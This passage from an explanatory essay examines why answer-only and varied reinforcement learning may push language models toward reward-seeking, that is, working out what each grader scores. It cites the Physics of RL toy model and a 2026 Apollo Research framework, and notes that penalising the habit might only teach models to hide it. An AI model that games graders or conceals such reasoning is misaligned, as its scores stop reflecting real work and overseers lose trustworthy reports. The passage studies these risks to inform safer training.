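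The o3 study doesn't compare types of reward either. A learned grader would also give a model an incentive to produce whatever the grader scores highly, and the grader's flaws might strengthen that incentive. Applying the contrastive method to otherwise identical runs, one with an answer check and one with a learned reward, could settle whether the type of reward makes a difference.

### Why varied training may favour general strategies

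The obvious remedy for narrow skills is to train on more kinds of tasks, but this may also encourage models to seek reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

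Suppose a training run makes 10,000 useful updates, split evenly among the kinds of tasks it covers. If it covers 10 kinds, about 1,000 updates will reinforce a trick that works on only one of them, but if it covers 1,000 kinds, only about 10 will. In both cases, all 10,000 updates can reinforce a strategy that works on every task, as long as what the model learns on one task carries over to the others.

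An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, describes the competition in more detail. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that use reasoning about the reward and those that use a skill specific to the task. Each kind improves faster the more often the model uses it. On a single task, reasoning about the reward can come to dominate if it works better at the start and the specific skill improves slowly, or if it improves fast enough to overtake the specific skill. Adding tasks strengthens whichever kind transfers better. In the simulations, even a model that rarely reasoned about the reward at first came to do so regularly if the tasks were varied enough.

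These conclusions depend on the assumptions in *Physics of RL*, which warns readers not to take its details too seriously. It assumes that reasoning about the reward gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as specific skills do. It also assumes that getting better at the task doesn't help the reward-seeking attempts. One commenter objected that the model leaves out how much training it takes to learn a skill. If reward-seeking requires ordinary competence to work, developing that competence might be the better use of training.

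The same discussion includes the example of arithmetic, which is useful across many tasks but which nobody would call reward-seeking. This example matters more for the dispute about rewards, because varied training should favour arithmetic, checking one's work and breaking a problem into parts for the same reason that it favours thinking about the grader. Developers hope to get these general reasoning skills from reinforcement learning, but the pressure that spreads them also spreads the habit developers would rather avoid.

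Answer-only rewards select for whatever scores highest across all the training tasks, given what the model already tends to do. Supporters say that a model left free to reason in its own way will find the strategies best suited to the task, but the reward selects for those strategies only indirectly. With one narrow task and a good checker, the highest-scoring behavior will usually be some way of solving the task. When training covers thousands of tasks with many different graders, working out what each grader rewards could itself become a successful strategy.

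Penalising a model for openly discussing its reward might only teach it to hide the habit. Training directly on the conduct that developers want to spread to other tasks is more promising. OpenAI has used reinforcement learning on realistic conversations about health, law, education and other subjects to encourage honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare, and reports evidence that the benefits can extend beyond the training situations. Most of those traits have no answer key, so the results will depend on how well a grader can judge conduct.
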